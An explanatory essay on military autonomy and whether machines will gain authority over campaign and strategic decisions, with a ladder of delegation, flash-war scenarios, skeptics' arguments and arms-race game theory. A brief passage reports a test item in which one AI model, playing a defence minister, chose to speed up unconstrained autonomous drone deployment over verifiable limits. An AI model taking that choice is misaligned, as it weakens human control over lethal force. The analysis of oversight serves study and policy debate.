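# The spread of military autonomy from tactical to operational and strategic roles

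## What do tactical, operational and strategic autonomy mean?

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon, vehicle or piece of software to carry out a function without human input while it does so. Armed forces have relied on it for decades in narrow jobs, mainly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to react, and some attack drones now steer themselves onto a target that a pilot has picked. These decisions fall within a single fight, and soldiers, engineers and scholars disagree about whether machines will also decide larger matters, such as what an army attacks this month and in what order, or whether a country strikes back.

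Part of the disagreement comes from loose vocabulary. Diplomats have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Congress's research staff. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, warned in July 2026 that people routinely confuse labels such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A common working definition of an autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This is close to the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

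### Three levels of war

Armies sort their decisions into three levels. The tactical level covers single engagements and battles, in which forces find, choose and strike particular targets. The operational level covers campaigns, in which a headquarters arranges when and where many engagements happen to reach a military goal. This is usually the headquarters of a theatre (a whole region of war) or a corps (a formation of several divisions). The strategic level covers national decisions on starting, widening, limiting or ending a war, including the use of nuclear weapons.

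US Marine Corps doctrine describes the operational level, between the tactical and strategic levels, as the one where commanders combine the results of individual tactical actions to serve strategy. "Operational" in this sense does not refer to whether a system works or has entered service.

### One strike on a fuel depot

Suppose a NATO force is fighting an invader whose tanks run on fuel that arrives by rail, and a NATO missile destroys a fuel depot near the railhead. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to describe how the alliance decides on such a strike. NATO makes most of the decisions long before it launches the missile.

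At the strategic level, the North Atlantic Council, where all NATO member states sit, first decides whether the alliance will intervene. Its guidance sets the military objectives, the desired end state and the limits on force. It also approves broad sets of targets, such as fuel storage, but does not yet consider particular depots.

The guidance goes to the joint force commander, who runs the campaign. The commander decides to attack fuel supplies this month, before the invader's expected offensive, and to leave the bridges for later. This is an operational decision because it concerns the timing, order and purpose of dozens of attacks.

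The commander's staff then turn to particular targets. They work out which depots feed which divisions, check the intelligence and legal grounds for each, nominate some and rank them on a list. The depot by the railhead comes fourteenth. Other staff match weapons to targets and calculate how many missiles of each type they need. Picking one depot is a tactical decision even though a joint headquarters makes it, so the same office can do both operational and tactical work.

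The next step is getting permission to fire. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, says that someone with the right authority must accept the estimated risk to civilians, and that ministers and senior officials reserve decisions on some very sensitive targets for themselves. The decision may go back up to ministers if the depot is beside a hospital, but a much more junior officer can probably order the launch if it stands alone in a field.

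In flight the missile makes small decisions itself, such as how to hold its route, correct for wind and adjust its aim by comparing its camera image with a stored picture of the depot. Engineers call the last of these terminal guidance, meaning onboard steering to a target that a person has already chosen. A drone that circles over a stretch of road and attacks any fuel truck it recognises decides more. It performs autonomous target search, meaning that it looks for and chooses targets of a given kind within a given area, so no person selects the particular truck it attacks.

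Afterwards analysts judge whether the invader's tanks are running short of fuel, and the cycle starts again.

The size of the unit that carries out a decision does not determine the decision's level. In Afghanistan, according to Simonetti and Tripodi's *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (2020), the theatre commander often had to approve targets for squad and platoon operations. NATO doctrine leaves depots and rail yards to corps and divisions, but Tollast and colleagues observe that longer-range weapons from the front-line fight increasingly reach these targets. They warn that fast, decentralised striking could wear an enemy down without defeating it, because nobody would be aiming the strikes at the supply system as a whole. US Air Force doctrine, quoted by Ekelhof, calls the same failure "blind target servicing". Software that finds and hits trucks faster is therefore not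 running a campaign.

### Capability and authority

Delegated authority is permission for a system to make a given decision without a person approving it. A machine can be capable of making a decision without having permission to make it. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. US warships have an air-defence mode that detects incoming threats and shoots them down by itself once the crew switches it on. Such modes have existed for decades, but militaries have not used them widely in conflicts.

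Software can also shape decisions without having any authority over them. Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, hosts, manages and partly automates the US military's work on targets. A commander who approves a target list that Maven helped to build keeps the authority, but much of the selection has already taken place in the software and among the analysts who use it. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so much of the process could be automated before software has any role in firing a weapon.

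The value of such a signature depends on how much time people had to examine the target. In the American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, some reports put the number of strikes at nearly 900 in the first 12 hours, or more than one a minute. Tollast and colleagues attribute that rate to decades of accumulated data, and staffs can study a fixed site for days or weeks before anyone attacks it, so the rate doesn't prove that machines were deciding. A vehicle first spotted on the morning of a strike gets less scrutiny. Simonetti and Tripodi worry instead that leaders will treat a planning system as an oracle and stop listening to experienced staff. Leaders would then keep their formal authority, but the system's output would replace human judgement.

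### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control of weapons in terms of a loop. The term comes from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe combat. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine begins attacks and a person can stop them. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve attacks nor stop them.

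In an ordinary first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine, a pilot flies the drone using its camera feed, and a commander decides whether to attack. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it takes a crew of three to six people to hit one target with one drone.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects US Navy ships in the last moments before a missile hits. Sailors can set it to find and fire at missiles automatically while they supervise, which puts them "on the loop". Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, doubts that this supervision is of much use once the exchange is too fast for humans to react.

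The MK-60 CAPTOR, a US naval mine from the Cold War, is an example of a weapon with a human out of the loop. It waited underwater until it identified the sonar signature of an enemy vessel, then released the torpedo inside it without a human monitoring it.

The labels work in these cases because each has one attack and one moment at which a person either can or cannot step in. A campaign has no single moment like that. In the month of attacks on fuel, software might rank the depots, a colonel might approve the ranking in a batch, pilots might fly the missions against the depots, and drones might hunt trucks by themselves. There is a human in the loop for the attacks on the depots but not for those on the trucks, and for the ranking it depends on how long the colonel spent reviewing it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, raised much the same objection in reports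 that Leys discusses. A system can work under different degrees of control for different parts of a mission, and those degrees can change during the mission. The board preferred to specify which tasks fall to people and which to computers.

Stopping an autonomous system leaves more consequences in place when it runs a campaign than when it controls a single weapon. A sailor who overrides a Phalanx, an automated gun that defends a ship, ends one burst of fire, while a commander who halts a campaign on its ninth day cannot undo eight days of spent missiles, moved units and enemy reactions.

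CSIS would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon beyond the lone killer robot to include command software, so a program that assigns targets to drones would count as well as the drones themselves. This would not settle the colonel's case, because the CSIS definition still requires the system to act without further human intervention. Software that proposes targets and waits for a person to approve them falls outside the definition, no matter how much of the choice the software has made.

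CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues instead for human control over the entire targeting process, including technologies that contribute to targeting without making the final decision to engage. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, maps that process, with human decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. The case for considering these earlier decisions rests on an argument by SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, that autonomy never removes people from the decision entirely, but puts more time and distance between their decisions and the effects, and leaves them with less understanding of those effects.

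### A ladder of delegated decisions

Five levels, each defined by a decision, make it easier to describe how far authority has moved. A system is at a given level when it is allowed to make that decision without a person's approval.

| Rung | What the machine may decide | In the fuel campaign | Level of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steer to a chosen target | Hit the depot that the staff picked | Tactical |
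| 2 | Choose a target in a bounded area | Attack any fuel truck on a given stretch of road | Tactical |
| 3 | Allocate targets among many weapons | Share out thirty trucks among fifty drones | Tactical, shading into operational as the area and numbers grow |
| 4 | Sequence operations over days | Hit the railway first and the depots on day three, then pause to save missiles | Operational |
| 5 | Decide to retaliate or escalate | Answer an attack on a NATO port by striking refineries in the enemy's homeland | Strategic |

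The rungs measure authority, so a program that drafts a nine-day sequence for a general to approve is not on rung 4, however good the draft. It reaches rung 4 when headquarters lets it issue the orders itself. A military need not climb the rungs in order; it could let software schedule a whole campaign while people approve every shot, which would be rung 4 without rung 2. The loop terms are still useful within a rung, since an officer may or may not be able to interrupt a machine that allocates targets.

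The area and time over which a machine may make decisions matter as much as the number of decisions it may make. Permission to choose targets in a small patch of sea is close to what the CAPTOR mine had. The same permission across a province for a month would give a machine a good part of the decisions a corps staff now makes.

### Flash war

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems start or escalate by interacting faster than people can intervene. The name comes from stock market flash crashes, which critics blame on trading algorithms that respond to each other's sales by selling more, so that prices collapse before anyone understands what is happening. Financial markets now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too sharply. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war has nothing similar because there is no way to call a timeout.

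Such a war could start with or without a malfunction. Leys points out that a weapon might adopt a strategy of striking first that its commanders never foresaw. Experience would be of limited help, because both sides keep replacing their systems, and lessons from an encounter between two old systems may not apply to their successors.

Suppose that patrol drones from two navies meet in a strait. One classifies a manoeuvre as an attack and fires. The other side's drones fire back, divide the targets among themselves and sink a frigate, all within a minute. This requires autonomy only on rungs 1 to 3. But the drones in the strait soon run out of weapons or targets. For the clash to grow into a war at the same speed, machines would also have to send in more forces, open attacks on ports and airfields and order retaliation, which are decisions on rungs 4 and 5. If people make those decisions, escalation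 slows to the speed at which they can confer. This is the basis for the claim that a flash war needs autonomy on the upper rungs as well as the lower ones, and it is why skeptics of machine-speed war emphasize the distinction between levels.

Ministers who learn overnight that a frigate has been sunk would still decide for themselves how to respond, but they may be under pressure to answer quickly in a crisis that no person chose. Simonetti and Tripodi think the threat of a flash war may favour centralised decisions at the operational and strategic levels, which would leave a few senior people to decide with machine advice and very little time.

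A government could also delegate an upper-rung decision to a machine in advance without noticing. Scharre observes that a human officer can understand an order to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. He is unsure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way. An instruction such as "if fired on, destroy the launcher and whatever supports it" reads like a rule of self-defence on rung 2, but if the launcher is on the enemy's mainland, a machine that carries out the instruction escalates the war.

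## Why do skeptics expect autonomy to stay tactical?

Skeptics of machine-speed war mostly accept that machines will fight single engagements, but they doubt that armies will let machines run campaigns or order retaliation. Several of their reasons appear in a short argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

In a 2017 post, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Kyle Bogosian opposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which Elon Musk and more than 100 experts had just urged the United Nations to adopt. Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued that any machine good enough to replace soldiers would probably be at least as good as they are at avoiding errors. A commenter replied that algorithms could make small errors rarer but very large ones more likely, citing the 2010 flash crash, when share prices fell by around 10 percent within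 minutes. The commenter described a military equivalent in which American and Chinese weapons start an all-out war because of a mistake and stop almost at once, after 100 million people have died.

Bogosian answered that such a war would need automation "all the way up to the theatre level", and that this was not going to happen soon. The commenter then asked what would stop an arms race from reaching that level, since much the same had happened in finance.

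Bogosian is right that a clash between drones would not grow that large by itself, but a war can escalate within hours even if people make all the large decisions. Wiley, a US Navy submarine commander, and co-authors (2018) imagined a war in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange less than two hours after a crisis begins, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely such a war is, but it shows that skeptics could be right that people will keep making the large decisions and still underestimate the danger.

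Finance is a mixed precedent for military autonomy. Banks that adopt AI gain an advantage, which forces their competitors to follow and leaves supervisors no choice but to go along, according to World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*. But trading resembles a single engagement more than a campaign, because an algorithm makes many similar trades and gets quick feedback on each. Rescuing a failing bank is closer to theatre command, because such crises are rare, each differs from the last, and mistakes are very expensive.

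### Armies are slow to automate

Bogosian uses historical examples to argue that militaries adopt new technology slowly. German gunsmiths invented matchlock revolvers in the 16th century, but armies did not widely adopt repeating firearms until the 19th. Light automatic weapons for infantry date from the First World War but became standard individual weapons only in the early Cold War. The Kettering Bug, a guided attack missile, also dates from the First World War, yet air forces still dropped unguided bombs in Vietnam and later wars. Automatic tank loaders had existed for more than half a century when Bogosian wrote, but most industrialised countries still did not use them. In the 70 years after the Second World War, tank crews shrank from six to four and destroyer crews from 350 to 250. At that rate, navies would need another 140 years or so to halve a crew of 250.

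In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2023) attributes such delays to AI's need for supporting conditions. Cars could not replace horses until drivers had roads, repair shops and petrol stations. Commercial AI likewise depends on plentiful data, many chances to train and the rule of law, and war offers much less of all these. Lindsay doubts forecasts that war at machine speed is near. His main precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its designers wanted automation because interception left so little time to decide, but the project never got beyond research.

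Training data gets even scarcer higher up the chain of command. A long war can supply thousands of recorded drone strikes to train software on, but only a handful of campaigns.

Bogosian's examples mostly measure equipment and labour rather than the authority given to machines. A destroyer's crew size shows how much work the ship needs, but little about which decisions the crew leaves to machines. US warships had air-defence modes that could fire by themselves during the decades when crews shrank so slowly. Replacing an army's rifles takes factories and years of budgets, whereas a headquarters that already uses software to draft and send its orders could remove the approval step by changing the settings. Slow procurement therefore delays such software but does little to limit its authority once it is in use.

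Institutions can also move faster than tank crews. *What happens when war gets automated?*, by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, recounts that the US military established an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026, nine years after Bogosian's post. But setting up a command for autonomous weapons is still far from putting a machine in charge of one.

### Commanders can set the posture

Bogosian also thinks commanders can easily put machines in a peaceful, defensive or offensive posture, as they already do with manned units. No international rule stops countries from keeping forces on high alert at a border. Bogosian believes they refrain because they know mobilisation is dangerous, and that they would treat machines with the same care. A government could then field many autonomous weapons and still decide for itself whether to widen a war.

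The commenter worried that errors could cause a catastrophe even if militaries adopted a peaceful posture, and that nobody could easily tell which countries were breaking an agreement to adopt one. Foreign observers can see troops massing at a border, but they may not see a change in the software of drones already there.

A commander who sets a posture can also delegate more than intended. The commenter wanted a firm rule that no machine kills without human approval. Bogosian replied that no such hard cutoff is possible, because it is unclear whether a person must approve every shot or may give an ordinary fire order that covers many. A "defensive" posture, like a loosely worded rule of self-defence, may permit strikes across a border. The commander also cannot change the posture once orders stop reaching the weapons.

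Another reader of the post pointed out that weapons are the lowest of several layers of military AI. The higher layers include software for strategic planning, for control of all units and for early warning. Control from above is much less reassuring if software is also used at those levels, because a system that directs every unit can send a wrong command to all of them.

### A machine fit to command would know a scare from a war

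Bogosian argued that a machine able to run a theatre better than a general could also tell a border scare from a real war and plan against needless escalation. This is a reason to think high-level autonomy would be safe, and it supports the skeptics only indirectly, by setting a high standard for replacing generals. On Bogosian's account, running a theatre takes the same general abilities as governing a state or leading a company, so an army without a machine that capable would keep its generals.

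One reader found a way around that standard in Bogosian's own description of artillery. An officer or observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for risks to civilians and friendly troops, and gun crews carry out the request. No one person deliberates over the whole decision. The reader suggested that several machines could divide command in the same way and together do everything human commanders do, without any of them having general intelligence. Bogosian answered that it might be easier to give narrow programs ethical guidance.

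More can go wrong between programs than that answer suggests. One program might rank fuel depots correctly and another might schedule the missiles efficiently, while neither checks whether a month of such strikes looks to the enemy like preparation for an invasion. Someone has to be responsible for noticing such problems, and currently that is a human commander.

If speed wins battles, armies might also delegate decisions to machines that are not yet competent in a crisis. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wondered how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. The question came up in Scharre's interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours.

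### Weapons take time to arrive

Speed is not always decisive, however. *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022) advises philanthropic donors on reducing the dangers of military AI, including nuclear war. A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that flash wars are likely only where decisions take longer than weapons take to have an effect. The reader gave the examples of short-range fights, cyberattacks, propaganda battles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, whose beams arrive almost instantly.

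Automating a decision saves a smaller share of the total time when the action that follows is slower. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship's crew takes 20 seconds to approve a laser shot. Automatic approval removes nearly the whole delay. If a staff takes 20 minutes to approve a strike and the missile then flies for an hour, automatic approval cuts the total from 80 minutes to 60, a saving of a quarter. An armoured division may need days to move, so a headquarters that decides in seconds gains almost nothing over one that takes an hour.

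The reader applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. An attack normally comes with some warning and a delay before impact. If the strike is limited, the defender does better to slow down and protect its forces. If the attacker is trying to destroy the whole arsenal, the defender's main option will be to retaliate, and deciding faster than the incoming weapons require adds little. A hasty response also risks starting a war over a false alarm. The reader allowed for one exception, a country so good at stealth, deception and coordinated attack that it could disable its enemy without warning. Otherwise the reader preferred to automate the sensors, because software that exposes false alarms sooner gives leaders more time to think.

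Ruhl agreed that physics limits the speed of war, and that automation could allow more time for decisions, though only if governments make good choices. But a fast conflict can still set off a slow one. For example, if automated cyberattacks accidentally spread into a country's nuclear control systems, its leaders might think an enemy was preparing a first strike.

Many missiles can also be in flight at once, but the officers who approve strikes must divide their attention among all of them. An officer who needs 20 minutes per strike would take more than five days, working nonstop, to approve 400. To launch that many in one day, even with slow missiles, a headquarters must add officers, examine each strike less or stop approving strikes individually. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that commanders may rely on AI recommendations rather than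 wait for a detailed analysis. Weapon speed therefore gives skeptics a good argument against instant retaliation, but a weaker one against automation in a campaign with thousands of targets.

### Headquarters use AI to process data

Bogosian mostly reasoned about what armies would do, while Anthony King's *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) examines what they did over the previous decade. King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, drew on more than 120 interviews with people in defence, government, think tanks and the technology industry in the United States, Britain and Israel. He concludes that AI will not replace commanders or combatants. Armed forces have used it to process more data, and faster, than humans can, and he expects them to continue. It helps them understand the battlefield, plan, choose targets and conduct cyber operations.

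The large change King describes is in who works at headquarters. Civilian technologists now work beside military staff to build and adjust the software, a partnership King calls a military-tech complex. His findings bear directly on the operational level, because a headquarters is where software would first have to take over a campaign. But they describe the recent past and come from people inside the organisations he studied. An officer can truthfully describe a program as an aid without knowing how often colleagues overrule it.

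Amer Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University, challenges King on this point with King's own evidence from Gaza, where Israeli officers had only seconds to confirm some targets that software had selected. Alnajar argues that at this pace people merely approve the algorithm's choice. King mentions automation bias, the well-documented tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, only once and does not apply it to his cases. He maintains that commanders who defer to AI are still making "a collective human choice", but Alnajar replies that choosing to defer is not meaningful oversight. Jacobin's review *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* suggests that armies may keep a procedural form of human control partly to deflect responsibility.

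The Gaza cases are serious evidence that people gave only cursory approval at the tactical level, where software picked particular people to attack. They do not show a machine deciding the order or purpose of a campaign. But cursory approval could spread to higher levels of command. According to the University of Exeter, Simona Soare, a panellist at the launch of King's book, thinks AI may soon filter information so thoroughly that it frames a commander's thinking and perhaps even determines it. Soare has run extensive experiments and simulations with armed forces.

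### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgment

King's conclusion has a counterpart in economics. When bread gets cheaper, demand for butter rises because people eat the two together. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning, by making prediction easier, has similarly raised the value of good data and human judgment, both of which are often missing in war.

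The argument depends on two definitions that appear in an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020). Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a fuel truck. Judgment means specifying what each outcome is worth. In standard decision theory, a decision-maker multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Prediction supplies the probabilities, and judgment supplies the values. A program may estimate very accurately the chance that a strike will kill civilians, but somebody still has to decide how large a chance the target justifies.

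Goldfarb and Lindsay then sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: weapons may hit the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

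The table only roughly matches the levels of war. Scheduling fuel trains for a whole theatre involves good records and a clear goal, so an army might automate that before it trusts a drone to recognise one camouflaged truck. Command stays with people because its data are poor and its goals disputed. An intelligent enemy will try to keep the data poor, either by corrupting them or by inventing tactics they don't cover. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to drag on and even junior soldiers to need more judgment.

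Skeptics allow an important exception when people can define in advance which action should follow which conditions. One judgment can then cover many cases, and a machine can carry it out. In medicine, for example, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while diabetes or depression calls for a fresh decision about each patient. In war, a government could write a one-sentence rule for retaliation, and a computer could follow it even if the rule were terrible. The difficulty of automating judgment therefore keeps humans in charge only if leaders want to judge each case as it comes and believe they will have time to do so.

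The skeptics' claims about what AI can do have held up less well than their claims about values. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay described nearly every impressive achievement of AI as a triumph of prediction. By 2023 Lindsay was writing about programs that seemed to be mastering creative writing, software design and graphic art. Given such programs, it is harder to argue that AI cannot do the work of a planning staff, but who should set the aims of a war remains an open question. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) similarly expects AI to improve strategic planning but thinks that nobody can rely on it for judgment.

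### What the skeptics' assumption predicts

Bogosian put no date on theatre-level automation, and Lindsay's joke never expires. In a form that evidence could contradict, their assumption is that machines will gain authority on rungs 1 to 3 of the ladder of delegated decisions, while people keep rungs 4 and 5 even after software becomes able to do the work. Several narrower predictions follow from the skeptics' arguments:

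- Headquarters will use software to draft plans, and staffs will have enough time to examine its drafts and will sometimes reject them.
- Authority will spread fastest where people decide more slowly than weapons arrive, as in short-range air defence and cyberattacks.
- Commanders will be able to take authority back in a crisis or after an accident, and their orders will reach the machines in time.
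- A rival with faster machines will not push a military into giving up its campaign decisions.

The skeptics could still be right if a million drones hunted trucks by themselves, or if a program planned better than any human staff in exercises. They would be wrong if a headquarters let software issue several days of orders without approval, or if a government let software order retaliation. A general who approved a machine's campaign plan too quickly to have read it would be harder to classify, because a human would still hold formal authority but the skeptics' prediction about staffs and their time would have failed.

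## What could push authority up the chain of command?

An army might hand campaign decisions to software it does not fully trust if it otherwise expected to lose to an enemy that had already done so. Most arguments that machines will gain authority at higher levels of command start from this fear. Slow approvals, jammed radio links and shortages of trained people add to the pressure, though much more at some levels of war than at others.

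### A game between two armies

Suppose two rival armies each decide whether to let machines make a certain kind of decision (delegate) or to keep it for people (hold), without knowing what the other will choose. If only one delegates, it gains a military advantage worth *a* and its rival loses *a*. An army that delegates also loses *c* through accidents, such as strikes on its own troops. If both delegate, the advantages cancel out, but each army still loses *c*. The table shows the result for one army, and the same rules apply to its rival.

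| | Rival holds | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Army holds** | 0 | −*a* |
| **Army delegates** | *a* − *c* | −*c* |

As an illustration, let *a* be 3 and *c* be 1. If its rival holds, an army gets 2 by delegating and 0 by holding. If its rival delegates, the army gets −1 by delegating and −3 by holding. Delegating is better in either case, so both armies delegate and get −1, although both would have got 0 if they had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

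If *c* rises to 5, both armies hold, because each does worse by delegating whatever its rival does. If the rival holds, delegating yields −2 and holding yields 0; if the rival delegates, the payoffs are −5 and −3.

In this version, delegating is the better choice whenever *a* is greater than *c*, whatever the rival does. The common argument that "they will do it, so we must" therefore fails when accidents are harmful enough. An army that holds while its rival delegates loses 3, but it would lose 5 if it delegated too.

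The argument works better if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. If *c* stays at 5 and a lone delegator still gains an advantage of 3, but the army it leaves behind loses 8, each army does best by matching the other. Both can safely hold, but if one comes to believe that the other is about to delegate, it will delegate too, and both end at −5. The Forge, an Australian military journal, similarly warns that in a crisis, a government that thinks its rival has dropped human restraint may escalate first because it fears that its own restraint leaves it exposed.

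*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, includes a prisoner's dilemma about strike drones that can kill without human confirmation. The model plays a defence minister who must either accept verifiable limits or speed up deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits. The test can't show whether real governments face the same dilemma over autonomy at the level of campaigns, because its scenario concerns weapons that pick targets (rung 2 of the ladder) and its designers set the payoffs.

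In the original game a rival's restraint is worth *a* to an army, whether or not the army delegates. This fits a proposal in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that each country should insist on its adversaries keeping human control of their forces. Such an agreement is difficult to enforce. Suppose the armies with *a* = 3 and *c* = 1 agree to hold, play the game every year, and each threaten to delegate for good if they catch the other cheating. An army that cheats gets 2 for one year and −1 every year after that. The agreement lasts only if each army values next year's result at least two thirds as much as this year's. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the threshold rises to about 82 percent.

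An army could easily hide violations of a rule requiring human control. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) complain that "human in the loop" is coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing. An inspector who found such a person at every console would have to report that the army was complying.

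### How the payoffs change from rung to rung

The game covers one kind of decision at a time, and the dispute is about how the advantage (*a*) and the harm from accidents (*c*) change at higher levels of command. If hunting trucks has *a* = 3 and *c* = 1, while ordering a campaign has *a* = 3 and *c* = 5, the same two armies will delegate truck hunting but keep control of campaign decisions, as the skeptics predict. For the opposite result, the advantage must grow faster than the harm from accidents.

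There are good reasons to expect *c* to rise. Bob Work, then still in office, told Breaking Defense (2017) that nobody had yet connected enough narrow AI systems in a network to see how they would interact. He was relying partly on the Pentagon's slow testing procedures to catch the problems. Testers can fire a guided missile at a target repeatedly, but they can't rerun a campaign against a real enemy, so on rung 4 an army would have to guess *c*. If it guessed too low, it would delegate as readily as if *c* really were low.

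The value of *c* also depends on what people would have done. Tired staff officers make mistakes, and if software made fewer, *c* could be negative and an army would delegate even without a rival. But people sometimes refuse to carry out a disastrous order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* asks whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons could allow for such disobedience. If they can't, an army that replaces its officers loses a safeguard that it may never have included in *c*.

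An army's accidents can also hurt the other side. Suppose again that *a* = 3 and *c* = 1, but that each army's accidents also lower its rival's payoff by 4, perhaps by dragging it into a war. Both armies still delegate, because neither bears the harm it does to the other, and each now ends up with −5. The prospect of a shared catastrophe therefore deters a government from delegating only to the extent that it counts the damage its own machines would do to it.

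There is less agreement about the advantage, *a*. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* warns that adversaries may remove humans from the loop entirely and so act faster than an American force that keeps them. But it limits the case for autonomy to certain very fast decisions, and says that people add value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. On that view, *a* is large for a ship under missile attack and small for a corps staff. The opposing view is that as lower-level units speed up, the staff eventually becomes the slowest part of the army.

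### When planning is the slow step

An illustrative strike takes 375 minutes: 360 for planning, 10 for approval and 5 for flight. If automatic approval and a faster weapon cut the last two steps to half a minute combined, the total falls to 360.5 minutes, a saving of about 4 percent. Nearly all further gains have to come from planning, where halving the time would save 48 percent of the original total. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

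Faster planning does not by itself give a machine any authority. Suppose software drafts a plan in 5 minutes, the staff take 55 minutes to examine it, and approval takes another 10. If the whole cycle takes 75 minutes, people account for 65 of them, and the cycle would take only 10 minutes without human involvement. A commander who wants more speed then has a strong reason to shorten or skip the examination, and skipping it for a series of operations would put the software on rung 4.

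In Gaza, the bottleneck similarly moved from finding targets to checking them, and the checks got shorter. The Forge recounts that Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, generated more than 37,000 potential targets early in the war, and that human reviews took about 20 seconds each. The number of targets made short reviews hard to avoid, whereas a campaign headquarters chooses among a few plans and can spend an afternoon reviewing each.

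Some of the delay is also useful. The Forge cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999, when slower decisions left time for discussion, diplomacy and second thoughts. Cutting the 55 minutes of examination would therefore raise *c* as well as *a*.

In many campaigns, planning time does not limit the pace of operations. A staff can plan Thursday's strikes while Tuesday's are in the air, so a six-hour planning process doesn't reduce the number of strikes per day. The delay matters only if the target moves or the situation changes within those six hours, and a fuel depot does not move. Supplies can limit the pace instead. If the railways bring forward forty missiles a day, a headquarters that can plan four hundred strikes an hour will still launch only forty a day. And if an enemy needs three days to reorganise after a strike, there is little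 reason to plan the next one in ten minutes.

The pressure to delegate planning disappears under those conditions. That pressure is greatest when targets move, munitions are plentiful and the enemy also replans quickly. Large numbers of cheap drones on both sides would produce roughly this situation.

### Broken links and too few people

If a pilot loses the radio link to an attack drone, the attack usually fails unless the drone can finish it alone. In a December 2015 speech, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said that jamming of satellite navigation had made Ukrainian drones fall out of the sky, and that the Pentagon was modifying an existing bomb to work without GPS (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015). Jamming gives an army a direct reason to put terminal guidance, and perhaps target search, on board the weapon.

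Jamming does not give a headquarters a reason to install a machine commander. The staff work in the same building as the general, so they can talk without radios. If the headquarters loses contact with its brigades, any program running there loses contact too. The traditional remedy is to tell brigade commanders beforehand what the operation is meant to achieve and let them carry on, which moves authority down to other people. Work reported that Ukrainian commanders came under artillery fire within minutes of using their radios, which is another reason to give orders in advance and then stay off the radio.

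Even the authority to use nuclear weapons can move down the chain of command without AI. Work called it "a scary thought" that the United States planned in 1956 to give battalion commanders the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon, and the authority to fire it.

Lost communication links could still lead to rung 4 if an uncrewed force stays out of contact for a long time. If a group of drones spends a week behind enemy lines and is allowed to decide whether to attack the railway or the depots first and when to pause, it is running a small campaign. Uncrewed submarines are the most obvious candidates for such missions.

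A shortage of operators also affects the front first. Work wanted a single mission commander to direct a whole swarm, instead of several operators for each aircraft. If fifty drones each needed a decision every ten minutes, that commander would face 300 decisions an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and would have to leave most of them to swarm software (rung 3). Campaign decisions don't multiply this way, because an army with ten times as many drones still has to decide only once whether the railway comes before the depots.

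Headquarters can also run short of people when institutions weaken. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that a long war in a fragile state could wear down its institutions until leaders use AI in place of officials for intelligence, coordination and decisions. The paper adds that AI might instead strengthen such institutions, for instance by improving records and reducing corruption. The outcome would depend largely on whether the software helped the remaining officials to supervise or replaced them.

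### Rivals that trust people less

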